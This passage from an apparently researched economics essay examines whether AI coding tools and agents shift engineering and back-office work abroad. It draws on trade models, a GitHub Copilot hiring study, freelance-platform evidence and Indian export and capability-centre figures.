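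AI might also take over tasks that firms could not offshore because nobody could write down how to do them. Older software needed explicit rules, but AI learns from examples, so it can acquire some of the tacit knowledge that makes offshoring expensive. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, consider this the main difference between AI and earlier automation.

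Automation also leaves fewer people to pay, so the wage gap matters less. In an article for the business school IMD, Baldwin argues that automating factories narrows the cost difference between countries, because goods are cheaper to make in China thanks to cheaper labour, not cheaper robots. The same reasoning applies to software. At a friction of 2.5, moving the work of ten Seattle engineers saves $300,000 a year. If agents take over all but three engineers' worth of that work, moving the rest saves $90,000. A Bangalore office that costs an extra $200,000 a year in managers, flights and legal fees would pay for itself in the first case and lose money in the second.

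Finally, the team at home may adopt the tools sooner or use them better. *AI meets trade* (2026), a model of many countries and industries, finds that countries slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports but need strong adoption of their own to stay competitive in the industries most exposed to AI. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Differences on that scale could easily outweigh a modest fall in the friction of offshoring. They matter less when a company runs its own capability centre, because it can give staff in Bangalore the same tools on the same day as staff in Seattle.

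Some of these effects depend on whether the AI only advises people or does the work itself. An assistant that explains code makes a junior programmer in Bangalore more useful, but an agent that writes the code may leave that programmer with nothing to do. Ide and Talamàs built this distinction into a model of the world economy.

### Workers, solvers and agents

The cost rule treats wages and the price of AI as fixed, but both will change if firms move a lot of work abroad or hand it to agents. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) study where work ends up after these changes. Their model extends their earlier single-economy model, and both build on a theory of the firm that Garicano proposed in 2000.

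People in the model have the same amount of time and differ only in how much they know. A person at work meets problems of varying difficulty, solves those within her knowledge, and can ask someone more knowledgeable about the rest. Helping takes up the helper's time. In Garicano's notation, z is a person's knowledge, which is also the share of problems she can solve alone, and h is the time it takes to help with one problem. One helper can then support

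1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. Take workers who can solve 60% of problems, so that z = 0.6, and suppose that helping takes half as long as an ordinary attempt at a problem, so that h = 0.5. One helper can support five of them. If the helper can solve 90% of problems, the six people together solve 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 problems in the time that each worker spends on one. Working separately, they would solve only 5 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9.

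Firms therefore give routine work to people who know less ("workers" in the model) and reserve people who know more ("solvers") for the exceptions. Many software teams work roughly this way, with a senior engineer who spends the day on problems the juniors couldn't solve.

Ide and Talamàs then divide the world into an Advanced Economy and an Emerging Economy. Before AI, the Advanced Economy specialises in solving problems and the Emerging Economy in routine knowledge work. An architect in Seattle who answers questions from programmers in Bangalore in effect exports problem-solving and imports routine work.

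In this model, AI is a technology that turns computing power, or compute, into agents. All the agents have the same level of knowledge, and each is a perfect substitute for a human with that knowledge. An autonomous agent can do routine work or solve problems for others. Compute is plentiful compared with human time, and all of it is in the Advanced Economy. Firms can run as many copies of the agent as their compute allows. This makes AI quite different from a new supply of foreign workers, who vary in what they know and have limited time.

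### Basic and advanced AI

Suppose first that the agents are basic, with the knowledge of the people who did routine work before AI. The best solvers switch from helping humans to helping agents, which do routine work cheaply and in large numbers. The humans still doing routine work compete with the agents and have to take their difficult problems to weaker solvers. The most knowledgeable of the former routine workers become solvers to fill the gap.

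Many of those who move up live in the Emerging Economy. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, a summary from IESE, the business school where Ide and Talamàs teach, explains that the region becomes less specialised in routine work as AI agents take over that work and people advance. The Advanced Economy's net exports of problem-solving fall, and if the shift is large enough, the Emerging Economy becomes the net exporter.

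Advanced agents, which have the knowledge of the old solvers, have the opposite effect. The Advanced Economy gains a large new supply of problem-solvers because the compute is there. Solvers need routine workers to bring them problems, so demand for routine workers in the Emerging Economy rises. The least knowledgeable solvers lose their advantage and go back to routine work. In the one-economy version, advanced AI benefits both the most knowledgeable people, who can hand routine work to agents, and the least knowledgeable, who get cheap expert help.

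At a conference in Vienna in 2025, Ide and Talamàs summed up the trade results as less offshoring if AI is basic and more if it is sophisticated. The offshoring in their summary is of routine work. For high-productivity work the results are the reverse, so the fear about valuable engineering is more likely to come true with basic AI. If AI is basic, engineers in Bangalore move into the more valuable work and may begin to export it, whereas with advanced AI the Advanced Economy exports more of that work than before.

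However, higher exports of problem-solving don't guarantee more jobs for engineers in Seattle, because AI agents do some of the exported work. The people they displace move into routine work, where they compete with people in Bangalore. A country could therefore export more expertise while many of its engineers do less valuable work.

### Where the computing power is

In the model, an AI agent's work is a product of the region where its compute runs. When an engineer in Bangalore asks an agent running in a Virginia data centre how to fix a bug, India imports problem-solving from the United States, even though no American engineer answered the question. If the same agent ran in Mumbai, there would be no import. Part of the result for advanced AI therefore depends on the assumption that all compute is in the Advanced Economy. A large build-up of data centres in India would weaken that part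 of the result, even if people's knowledge in both countries stayed the same.

Location also affects who receives the money. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) examines countries that rent agents from abroad, using Brazil as its numerical case. A Brazilian accounting firm can use a foreign agent to serve more clients with the same paid hours, but Brazil has to pay for the agent out of its foreign earnings. How much of the saving stays in the country depends on the supplier's bargaining power. If suppliers can claim more than about 15% of the gain, a small increase in local services' use of foreign agents lowers Brazil's value added at constant prices, however little the agents cost to run. This result assumes a wage floor and some idle labour. Residents still get cheaper services, though. The paper also warns that the terms can worsen over time, because a country that loses the skills to do the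 work itself will be in a weak position when it renews the contract.

Britain fits poorly into a two-region model. Its people have skills similar to those in the Advanced Economy, but many of its firms pay American companies for AI. A London bank that replaces programmers with an American AI agent sends part of what it spent on their wages abroad, much as it would if it hired programmers in Bangalore.

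### Limits on what agents may do alone

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that isn't autonomous because of regulation or technical limits. It can give advice but can't do routine work by itself. A coding assistant that suggests the next few lines is close to this kind of AI, while an agent that fixes a bug overnight is autonomous.

In the one-economy model, autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people and non-autonomous AI the least knowledgeable, though total output is higher with autonomous AI. The benefits differ partly because autonomy raises the price of AI advice. Compute is plentiful enough that some autonomous agents work alone, and what they earn sets the rent for all of them. An agent that can solve 60% of problems unaided will not be rented out as an adviser for less than it could earn by solving them. Non-autonomous agents cannot work alone, so compute loses that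 alternative use and advice becomes much cheaper. The least knowledgeable workers then get cheap help and face no competition from agents.

Studies of AI at work can reach opposite conclusions about beginners because they cover different kinds of AI. Assistants that only advise beginners make them more productive, while agents with a beginner's knowledge replace them. Offshore teams with many juniors therefore benefit most from tools that can't yet do the juniors' job.

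In the two-region model too, a worldwide limit on AI autonomy shifts AI's benefits towards lower-skilled workers but lowers output. A ban on autonomous agents in the Emerging Economy alone does little for these workers. The one-economy model suggests that this is because agents in the Advanced Economy still compete with them for routine work, and compute there still earns its full rent, so advice doesn't get cheaper. The most knowledgeable people in the Emerging Economy also lose the agents they would have put to work. On this view, restricting agents in India would do little to protect its junior programmers, and a restriction in the United States, where most of the compute is, would have more effect.

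### The assumptions behind the results

The replication code (2025) for the two-region paper uses only simulations and no outside data. The paper's results therefore indicate the direction of change but don't estimate how many jobs would move or when.

They also depend on ranking everyone, human or machine, on a single scale of knowledge. An AI system may be better than a senior engineer at designing an algorithm but worse than a new office manager at guessing which customer is about to leave. It would then be advanced for some tasks and basic for others within the same company, and the two trade effects would work in opposite directions. The assumption that an agent perfectly replaces a person with the same knowledge has a similar weakness, because clients and regulators sometimes insist on a human who can take responsibility.

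The choice also depends on how plentiful compute is. If compute were scarce, an agent working alone would cost more to run than its output was worth, and firms would save agents for the most valuable uses. People, including those in Bangalore, would then keep more of the routine work.

The model also leaves out the central mechanism of premise 2. In the model, AI adds agents to the world's workforce but doesn't make it easier for a person in Bangalore to work with a person in Seattle. If AI did make this easier, work could move abroad even while basic agents reduced the need for foreign routine workers. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's rule covers this effect but takes wages as given, so neither model shows which effect is stronger. That depends on how quickly each cost falls, and evidence on hiring is a better guide than either theory.

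Finally, the model has no unemployment, only changes in roles and wages. That is a reasonable simplification for studying long-run trade, but it leaves out much of what matters to support workers. An engineer who moves from problem-solving to lower-paid routine work in the model might in practice be unemployed for months or leave Seattle, and the cafés near the old office would lose business in either case.

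## What AI tools have done to hiring at home and offshore

If AI tools have made engineers in Bangalore a better bargain, companies that bought the tools should have hired relatively more people there. This is hard to test because companies choose when to buy. In the sample that Raymond and Dillon studied, the firms that eventually adopted GitHub Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021, and technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before the company version went on sale. Relative to other firms, adopters' technical hiring fell 10% after the release of ChatGPT, while their technical headcount rose 7%. The same comparison could therefore be used to argue either that AI destroys programming jobs or that it creates them.

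### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

All the firms in the sample were already customers of GitHub, whose main product is a platform for storing and reviewing code. Their contracts came up for review about once a year, and GitHub had recorded the dates before it launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers must agree on new software. They meet anyway at a scheduled review, so a firm with a review in February tended to adopt Copilot earlier than a similar firm with a review in October. The date had little to do with how many engineers either firm meant to hire.

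Four quarters after its review, a firm was hiring about 7% fewer technical workers than firms still waiting for theirs (−0.073 in logs). But the review had led only about 21.5 in every 100 firms to adopt Copilot when they otherwise would not yet have done so. If those firms account for the whole difference, the effect on them is

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

in logs, or a fall of 29%. The same division gives a fall of about 40% for junior software engineers and no detectable change for experienced ones.

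Dividing by a small number also magnifies the error. The 95% interval for the 29% runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, and the one for junior engineers from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%, so both include zero. The effect of a review before this division is estimated more precisely. In monthly data, hiring falls 7.6% after a year, and the interval excludes zero. Raymond and Dillon also looked for a fall where Copilot could not have caused one. Reviews had no detectable effect on the hiring of accountants, and reviews in the year before the launch had none on the hiring of engineers. A real effect is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. The data also rule out a rise in departures of more than about 12% after a review.

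Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring per firm in the sample fell from 55.3 hires a quarter to 39.2. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on how far the estimate applies to firms that would have adopted the tool anyway. The rest has other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. Employment at the heaviest spenders grew by about 10% after they adopted AI, and entry-level headcount grew by 12%. Firms that spent little saw no significant change. Growing firms may simply buy more AI, a problem that using the contract dates avoids. Raymond and Dillon also studied a different group of firms, established multinationals with an average of about 8,000 staff. Smaller firms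 may respond to cheaper software by expanding.

When hiring experienced software engineers, firms favored experience and inside knowledge more after a review, although they should care less about both if AI tools really help newcomers understand an unfamiliar codebase. New hires had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while the number of posts filled from within did not detectably change. This preference would benefit an engineer who already works in a company's Bangalore office, but it doesn't encourage a company to start a team of new hires there.

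### India and headquarters compared

Raymond and Dillon estimated the effect of a review on technical hiring in India and, separately, in the country where each firm has its headquarters. They used the 4,509 firms that had at least one employee in India, in any kind of job, in 2021 or 2022. The intervals in the table are calculated from their estimates and standard errors.

| Four quarters after a review | India | Headquarters country |
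|---|---|---|
| Change in log technical hires (standard error) | −0.060 (0.189) | −0.029 (0.054) |
| 95% interval, in logs | −0.43 to +0.31 | −0.13 to +0.08 |
| 95% interval, in per cent | −35% to +36% | −13% to +8% |
| Change in the chance of any technical hire in a quarter (standard error) | +2.9 points (1.9) | +1.6 points (2.5) |

Hiring fell slightly more in India than at home, but the gap between the two estimates is 0.031, and the standard error of the Indian estimate is six times that gap. On this evidence, a company that used to hire 100 engineers a year in India could now be hiring anywhere from 65 to 136. The test does not support premise 2, but it cannot rule out a large shift towards India or a steep fall in hiring there.

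These estimates also measure the effect of reaching a review, not of adopting Copilot. If a review raised adoption in this group by the same 21.5 percentage points, the upper end of the interval for Indian hiring would mean that firms that adopted Copilot because of the review more than quadrupled their Indian hiring. That is hardly plausible, but the data do not rule it out.

The estimate of −0.060 covers 2,368 firms, and only the quarters in which they hired technical workers in India. The chance that a firm hired any technical workers there in a given quarter averaged about 28%. It rose after a review, and by more than it did at home. That difference is also within the margin of error, but it is a reason not to make much of the steeper Indian slowdown that Raymond and Dillon cautiously mention.

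The test misses offshoring through suppliers because it counts only people whose online profiles name the firm as their employer. If a bank sends more work to India by signing a bigger contract with Infosys, the test does not count the people doing that work as the bank's employees.

The data end in June 2025, and Copilot in those years mainly completed lines or functions and answered questions about the code. Anthropic didn't release the enterprise version of its rival tool, Claude Code, until that August. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix real problems from 12 Python projects, the best models' scores rose from under 5% in 2023 to nearly 80% by early 2026. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. A team in Bangalore that spent 2024 working through tickets with Copilot's help now competes with software that can handle the tickets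 itself. Even a precise estimate from 2024 would therefore be a poor guide to hiring in 2026.

### Why a more productive worker may not be in more demand

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI tool made customer support agents in the Philippines more productive, which is good evidence that AI can make offshoring easier. The finding doesn't show whether the company then wanted more Filipino agents.

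Raymond and Dillon use an accounting identity that keeps the two questions apart. For any group of workers,

workers needed = the group's share of the work × total work ÷ output per worker

If 100 agents in Manila each become 30% more productive and the number of customer problems stays the same, the company needs only 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77, agents. It has to find 30% more work to keep all 100 busy.

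Some of that work may come from customers, if cheaper support leads the company to offer more of it. Suppose the price falls in line with labour costs, and each 1% fall in price raises the amount of work by ε%. The number of workers then changes by a factor of 1.3^(ε − 1). If ε is 0.5, the company keeps 88 agents, and if ε is 1.5, it hires 14 more. For support, ε is probably closer to 0.5, because people ask for help when something breaks, however cheap the help is. For software, it may well be closer to 1.5, since most companies want many programs they can't afford.

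The company could also close a call centre in Ohio and send its calls to Manila. That would raise the Manila team's share of the work, as premise 2 predicts, but an offshore team's share can also fall. Novices tend to gain most from AI in experiments, yet the fall in hiring after Copilot was concentrated in junior coding jobs. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job, and that senior engineers may now use the tool for work they used to hand down. A senior engineer in Seattle who used to send a specification to Bangalore every evening could give it to the tool instead. The Bangalore team would then lose that work even though the tool had made the team more productive.

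South Asia's business process outsourcing industry runs call centres and back offices for foreign clients. The World Bank (2026) reported in a presentation on the region that, as the industry rapidly adopted AI, its exports surged and younger, upper-mid-skilled workers lost jobs. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused either change, but the combination makes rising exports of offshore services weak evidence of rising offshore employment.

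Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* covers a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that companies were gaining from AI by dropping outsourcing suppliers and outside agencies, not by cutting their own staff. The firms cut between $2 million and $10 million of spending on outsourced business processes. Axios describes the workers affected as mostly offshore, although an outside agency may be local. Cancelling a contract is easier than dismissing employees, so outsourced work may go first even where AI could do the work of the firm's own staff just as well.

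### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms show changes in demand sooner than company payrolls, because clients hire for one small job at a time and can stop at any moment. Many of the workers are telemigrants in Baldwin's sense.

Demand fell quickly for work that ChatGPT could do. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, cites a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu in which posts for the writing and coding jobs most open to automation fell by 21% within eight months, relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that found smaller effects on individual freelancers. Those in more exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. High ratings did not protect freelancers, and those who had them may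 have lost more than the rest.

Other freelancers gained. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and found that, after ChatGPT's release, demand rose for skills that it complemented or did not affect and fell for skills that it could replace. One study in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more. American web developers tended to gain more than those elsewhere, which is the opposite of what premise 2 requires, though the tools of that period were much weaker than today's.

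Hasan's own research consists of interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025. Twenty-one of them used AI in their work, 16 thought it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. A search-engine specialist said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A former graphic designer recalled an unwritten rule against designing a logo for under five dollars, and said people now did it for one to three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI. Only three of the 30 mentioned pressure on prices, so the interviews show how AI can lower prices but not how often it does.

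Clients also do part of the job themselves. A web developer told Hasan that many now build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer. In interviews for *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), other freelancers said that clients pay less for correcting AI output than they once paid for original work. In both cases, AI does routine work that clients used to buy from abroad, and the work that remains is harder.

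### Choosing a stranger from an application

A client hiring a programmer online may get applications from strangers in several countries. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how clients chose among applicants for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job.

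Then AI made tailoring an application almost effortless. Clients became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish the job. To estimate the effect, Galdin and Silbert built a model from the older data and simulated a market in which applications carry no information about ability. In that market, clients hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages are 5% lower. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when clients choose mainly on price. The simulation isolates this one effect, so the percentages are not forecasts of AI's overall effect on the platform.

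The loss of the signal could increase or reduce offshoring. Workers in low-wage countries gain if clients choose on price, but clients who worry more about making a bad hire may prefer someone they can meet or someone a trusted firm has already interviewed. Platform records are a weak substitute for the signal, since observable characteristics such as a worker's reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A multinational with its own recruiters in Bangalore is less affected, which may favour capability centres over individual telemigrants.

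### Evidence of a move towards cheaper workers

Some recent evidence fits premise 2 better. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the job categories most exposed to AI, such as translation, fell by about 7% relative to unexposed categories. They also used freelancers' profiles and hourly rates to predict how many contracts they would get. In exposed categories, education, experience, reputation and other profile information became less important to the prediction, while hourly rate became slightly more important.

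Demand also moved from the more expensive half of freelancers to the cheaper half. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the gap in demand between them narrowed by 3.2% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, which is within the margin of error. In the last four quarters, up to March 2026, the figure was 7.9%, which is statistically significant. Siddiq and Zhang think AI makes different people's work more alike, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a better worker.

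If they are right, lower-cost countries should gain, because a designer in Manila usually charges less than one in Chicago. But the study compares freelancers by price, not country, so the cheaper half also includes beginners in Chicago. The sample leaves out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026, which may have hidden some of the losses. In the exposed categories, cheaper workers were gaining a larger share of the work, but the total amount of work was shrinking.

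*Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) describes a more direct test of whether AI helps people abroad. Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li compared native and non-native English speakers on Upwork in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. The market was shrinking for both groups, but non-native speakers lost 1.5% fewer jobs, and their total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to native speakers' earnings. Fluent non-native speakers also won more clients in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The gains were clearer in engineering than in administrative support and customer service.

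Non-native speakers were already catching up before ChatGPT came out, however. When Cao and Li repeated the analysis as though it had come out a year earlier, they still found gains of 1.3% in jobs and 3.2% in total earnings. Subtracting these from the main results leaves 0.2% and 2.3%. This is a rough estimate, because the earlier trend might have slowed or sped up on its own, but it suggests that ChatGPT accounts for less than half of the gain in earnings and hardly any of the gain in jobs. Cao and Li acknowledge that their main results may overstate its effect.

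### What employers in India report

Economists at the bank Nomura counted 83,100 AI-related hires in India since 2022, against 31,921 layoffs and departures, according to The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds* (2026). The count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to create, so the net gain may be smaller than these figures suggest.

The Indian think tank ICRIER surveyed 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, with support from OpenAI, which has an interest in reassuring results. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs* reports that hiring slowed modestly, mostly at entry level, and that demand grew fastest for the technical and analytical occupations most exposed to AI. Junior hiring also fell at the multinationals, while hiring of experienced engineers held up, so India does not seem to have picked up the junior jobs that firms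 stopped creating elsewhere.

The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (2026) is gloomier, warning that job prospects in the region are eroding in activities exposed to AI. According to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*, the update found slower hiring among multinationals' affiliates and among firms that supply global value chains. Those employers would be hiring faster if AI had made Indian engineers a much better bargain. But premise 2 is about relative costs, and hiring may have slowed even more at the multinationals' headquarters, which would mean that India's share of the work still rose.

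## Where engineering jobs have moved since 2020

Testing premise 3, that firms do move high-value work abroad, requires employment figures for both home and abroad. Revelio Labs produced a broad set of these figures with two academic economists, Aaron Sojourner of the Upjohn Institute and Elton Mykerezi of the University of Minnesota. They used online professional profiles to count the staff of American companies with more than 50 employees, and assigned each subsidiary's staff to its ultimate parent company.

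| Change in headcount, 2019 to 2024 | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| All staff of American multinationals | +32% | +16.7% |
| Jobs well suited to remote work | +48.7% | +34.2% |
| Jobs poorly suited to remote work | +28.6% | +28.9% |
| Jobs with larger pay savings abroad | +136.9% | +108.0% |
| Jobs with smaller pay savings abroad | +124.7% | +109.3% |

The growth rates in the lower rows look too high compared with the first row, probably because they average growth across roles or teams without weighting them by size. A team that goes from two people to six then counts as 200% growth. The useful comparison is between home and abroad within each row.

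Staff abroad grew about twice as fast as staff at home, but from a smaller base. The figures imply that a typical company with 1,000 staff in 2019 had about 275 of them abroad. By 2024 it would have had 363 abroad and 846 at home, a gain of 88 jobs abroad and 121 at home.

Job growth at home and abroad differed only in jobs suited to remote work, which Revelio identified from the share of recent vacancies that offered it. Many of the fastest-growing jobs abroad are well paid. The number of software engineers abroad rose by 78% and the number of data scientists by 74%. Revelio did not publish growth at home for each occupation, so it is unclear how much faster these two grew abroad. Across technology and consulting companies as a whole, jobs grew about 20 percentage points more abroad than at home. Aerospace and defence companies grew faster at home, perhaps because governments restrict who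 may see their designs.

Employment abroad also grew about 13 points faster relative to employment at home where foreign pay for a role was 10% lower. This estimate should not be extended to India. It would imply a gap of 87 points for an engineer paid a third of the American wage, but the gap was only 29 points for the half of jobs with the larger savings. American companies added staff fastest in Pakistan (79%) and India (63%), but their growth in the more expensive countries of Germany (28%) and Britain (24%) was also faster than at home.

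Profile data can misstate where engineering jobs have moved. Revelio corrects for uneven coverage, but if engineers in Pakistan have become more likely to post profiles, some of the apparent growth there may not be real. A company that buys a foreign competitor also appears to have expanded abroad, and the data exclude staff at suppliers such as Infosys.

Even so, high-value work has clearly grown faster abroad than at home, which is most of what premise 3 requires. The timing fits poorly with AI as the cause, because most of the shift came before ChatGPT was released. The share of staff abroad rose steadily from about 27% in 2017 until early 2022, then more slowly to just over 30% in 2024.

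### What India sells

India's trade figures are more recent and extend into the period of capable AI agents. The Reserve Bank of India surveys the country's software exporters every year about what they sold, to which countries, and whether their staff worked on the customer's site. The 2,363 companies that replied to the latest survey account for about 89% of estimated exports. Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026) gives the results for the year to March 2026.

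| Exports, $ billion | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 131.3 | 147.0 | +12% |
| Back-office work | about 55.8 | 56.0 | almost none |
| Engineering services | 10.8 | 12.0 | +11% |
| Software products | 6.8 | 6.4 | −6% |
| Total | 204.7 | 221.4 | +8.2% |

Growth in engineering and stagnation in back-office work would fit AI taking over routine tasks while valuable work moved to India, but the survey cannot show how much of the growth was in high-productivity work. "Engineering services" covers work such as product design and industrial automation, and makes up only 5% of the total. Most software engineers are counted under IT services, which includes both designing a new payments system and maintaining an old one. The figures are also in dollars and not adjusted for inflation, and a supplier that cuts its prices can have flat sales while doing more work.

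India has also gained ground on its competitors. Its exports of services delivered over the internet have grown by 45% since 2022, compared with 32% for the world, according to research by the bank ING reported in Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). That raises India's share of the world total by about a tenth. ING's economist Deepali Bhargava calls this "adaptation, not decline". But India was gaining in business services long before 2022, so the recent gain does not point to AI in particular.

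The big Indian suppliers have had little of this growth. India's software exports rose by 12.8% in 2025/26 by the Reserve Bank's balance-of-payments measure, which differs from the survey. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) compares this with a 3.6% rise in the combined revenue of the ten largest listed IT companies. Their revenue was equivalent to 72% of the country's software exports in 2017/18 and is now equivalent to 46%. The newspaper suggests this is because multinationals are giving more of the work to their own capability centres.

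### How much the capability centres own

The number of centres in India has grown by 32% since 2020/21, to 2,117, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026). They employ 2.36 million people and have revenue of $98.4 billion, mostly from their own parent companies. That is about $41,700 per employee. Average pay must be lower, because revenue also covers rent, equipment and any profit. The per-employee figure fits the earlier point that $4,500 a year is too low a wage for professional work in India, and it shows how much less the average centre employee costs than an engineer in Seattle.

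Whether these people do high-value work is harder to establish. Nasscom-Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026) sorts the centres into four stages:

- 13% exist mainly to save money and own little of what they work on
- 43% are building skills and delivering work well
- 39% own products or functions from end to end
- 5% lead part of the parent's business

By this count, 44% of centres own what they work on, a share given as "nearly 50%" in the press release. According to the release, 96% of the centres set up after 2020/21 began with a mandate to run a product or product portfolio.

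The two figures are hard to reconcile. About 500 centres are new, so if 96% of them really owned products, they would make up more than half of the roughly 930 centres in the top two stages. Only about 27% of the older centres would then have reached those stages, despite having had more time. More likely, a mandate on opening day is a looser standard than ownership in practice. Nasscom is the industry's trade association and Zinnov is paid to set up capability centres, so both have an interest in a generous count. The split also counts centres rather than people, so a centre with 50 staff and its own product counts as much as one with 10,000 staff who process invoices.

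Growth at the centres also overstates the growth of offshore engineering, because many of the recruits were already doing offshore work. Prokerala's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026) reports a survey by the recruiter Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry in which 41% of the centres' external hires came from IT services firms. When an engineer leaves Infosys to do similar work at a bank's own office in Bangalore, the centres' headcount rises, but no additional work has left America.

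### Cuts in India

India's global capability centres could lose up to 30,000 roles, according to Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026). That is about 1.3% of their staff. Actual cuts have been smaller, with market researchers counting between 5,500 and 6,000 layoffs in 2025. National Herald's *Indian global capability centres cut thousands of jobs amid AI-driven reset* lists AI, trade pressures and the wider economy among the causes. The centres added more than 150,000 jobs in the same period, according to The Mainstream's *AI-driven shifts reshape hiring trends in India's GCC ecosystem*.

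Some of the job cuts in India are part of global cuts, so they are weak evidence about India's position. PayPal dismissed about 220 people in India in August 2026, or 4% of its staff there, according to Outlook Business' *PayPal has cut around 220 jobs in India*. NDTV's *Visa Cuts 2,600 Jobs Amid AI Push* (2026) reports that Visa cut about 2,600 jobs worldwide, 7% of its workforce, but did not disclose how many were in India. India's share of Visa's workforce rose if the company cut less than 7% of its Indian staff and fell if it cut more.

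The suppliers have shrunk more. Tata Consultancy Services ended March 2026 with 584,519 employees, 23,460 fewer than a year before, according to NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*, an opinion piece. India's largest private employer therefore shrank by nearly 4% in a year when the country's software exports grew. AI has probably let the company do the same work with fewer people, and work has probably also moved to capability centres.

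Forecasts for the centres remain optimistic. Business Today's *AI will change workforce composition* (2026) cites a report that forecasts they will add 1.4 million jobs by 2031, even though AI and the merging of roles will reduce demand for routine jobs by 400,000 to 500,000. Such forecasts deserve little weight when the tools change every few months, but even people who expect the centres to grow think AI will slow that growth.

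### Call centres as an early warning

If AI replaces offshore workers before workers at home, call centres should be among the first places where it happens. The work is already remote, much of it is scripted, and Brookings rates 86% of a customer service representative's tasks as highly automatable. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles.

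Yet offshore employment in the Philippines has kept rising, nearly doubling between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to industry figures cited in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has made each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. AI may also make it easier to use foreign workers. Erik Brynjolfsson found that an early machine translation feature on eBay raised exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that AI may now be having a similar effect on labour.

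The Philippine figure is good evidence against a collapse before 2026, but weaker evidence about how AI affects call centres. It comes from an association that also represents IT and back-office firms, so it probably includes their staff, and most of the ten years it covers came before AI tools could hold a conversation. India's back-office exports look less reassuring because they were flat in dollars, which means they fell after inflation.

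Slok also cites national unemployment, which fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India between 2021 and July 2026. The effect he was looking for would barely show in these rates. ING estimates that India's software exports support 5.8 million workers, in a labour force of about half a billion. If one in ten lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. The same proportional loss among such workers in the Philippines, which has a labour force of around 50 million, would add 0.4 points. The recovery from the pandemic had a far larger effect on unemployment than either loss would. Many people who lose a call-centre job will also quickly take worse-paid work because they cannot afford to wait, so they will still be counted as employed.

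### Causes older than AI

The pay gap between Seattle and Bangalore explains where companies move engineering jobs, but it is decades old, so it cannot by itself explain why they moved them faster after 2017. Something else must have made it easier to employ cheaper workers abroad or more urgent to save money.

Remote work is a plausible cause of the shift abroad, since staff abroad outgrew staff at home only in jobs well suited to it. Those are largely the jobs most exposed to AI as well, so comparing occupations can't separate the effects of remote work and AI. Timing helps somewhat, because companies learned to run scattered teams in 2020 and had few useful AI tools before 2023. But remote work can't explain the whole shift, because the share of staff abroad was already rising before the pandemic.

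In Revelio's data, the move of engineering jobs abroad slowed from mid-2022, as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023, and technology companies that had been hiring for growth began to cut costs. This could have led them to hire more of the cheaper engineers abroad, but a new office in Bangalore is an investment that takes years to pay off, and a company short of cash may postpone it along with other spending.

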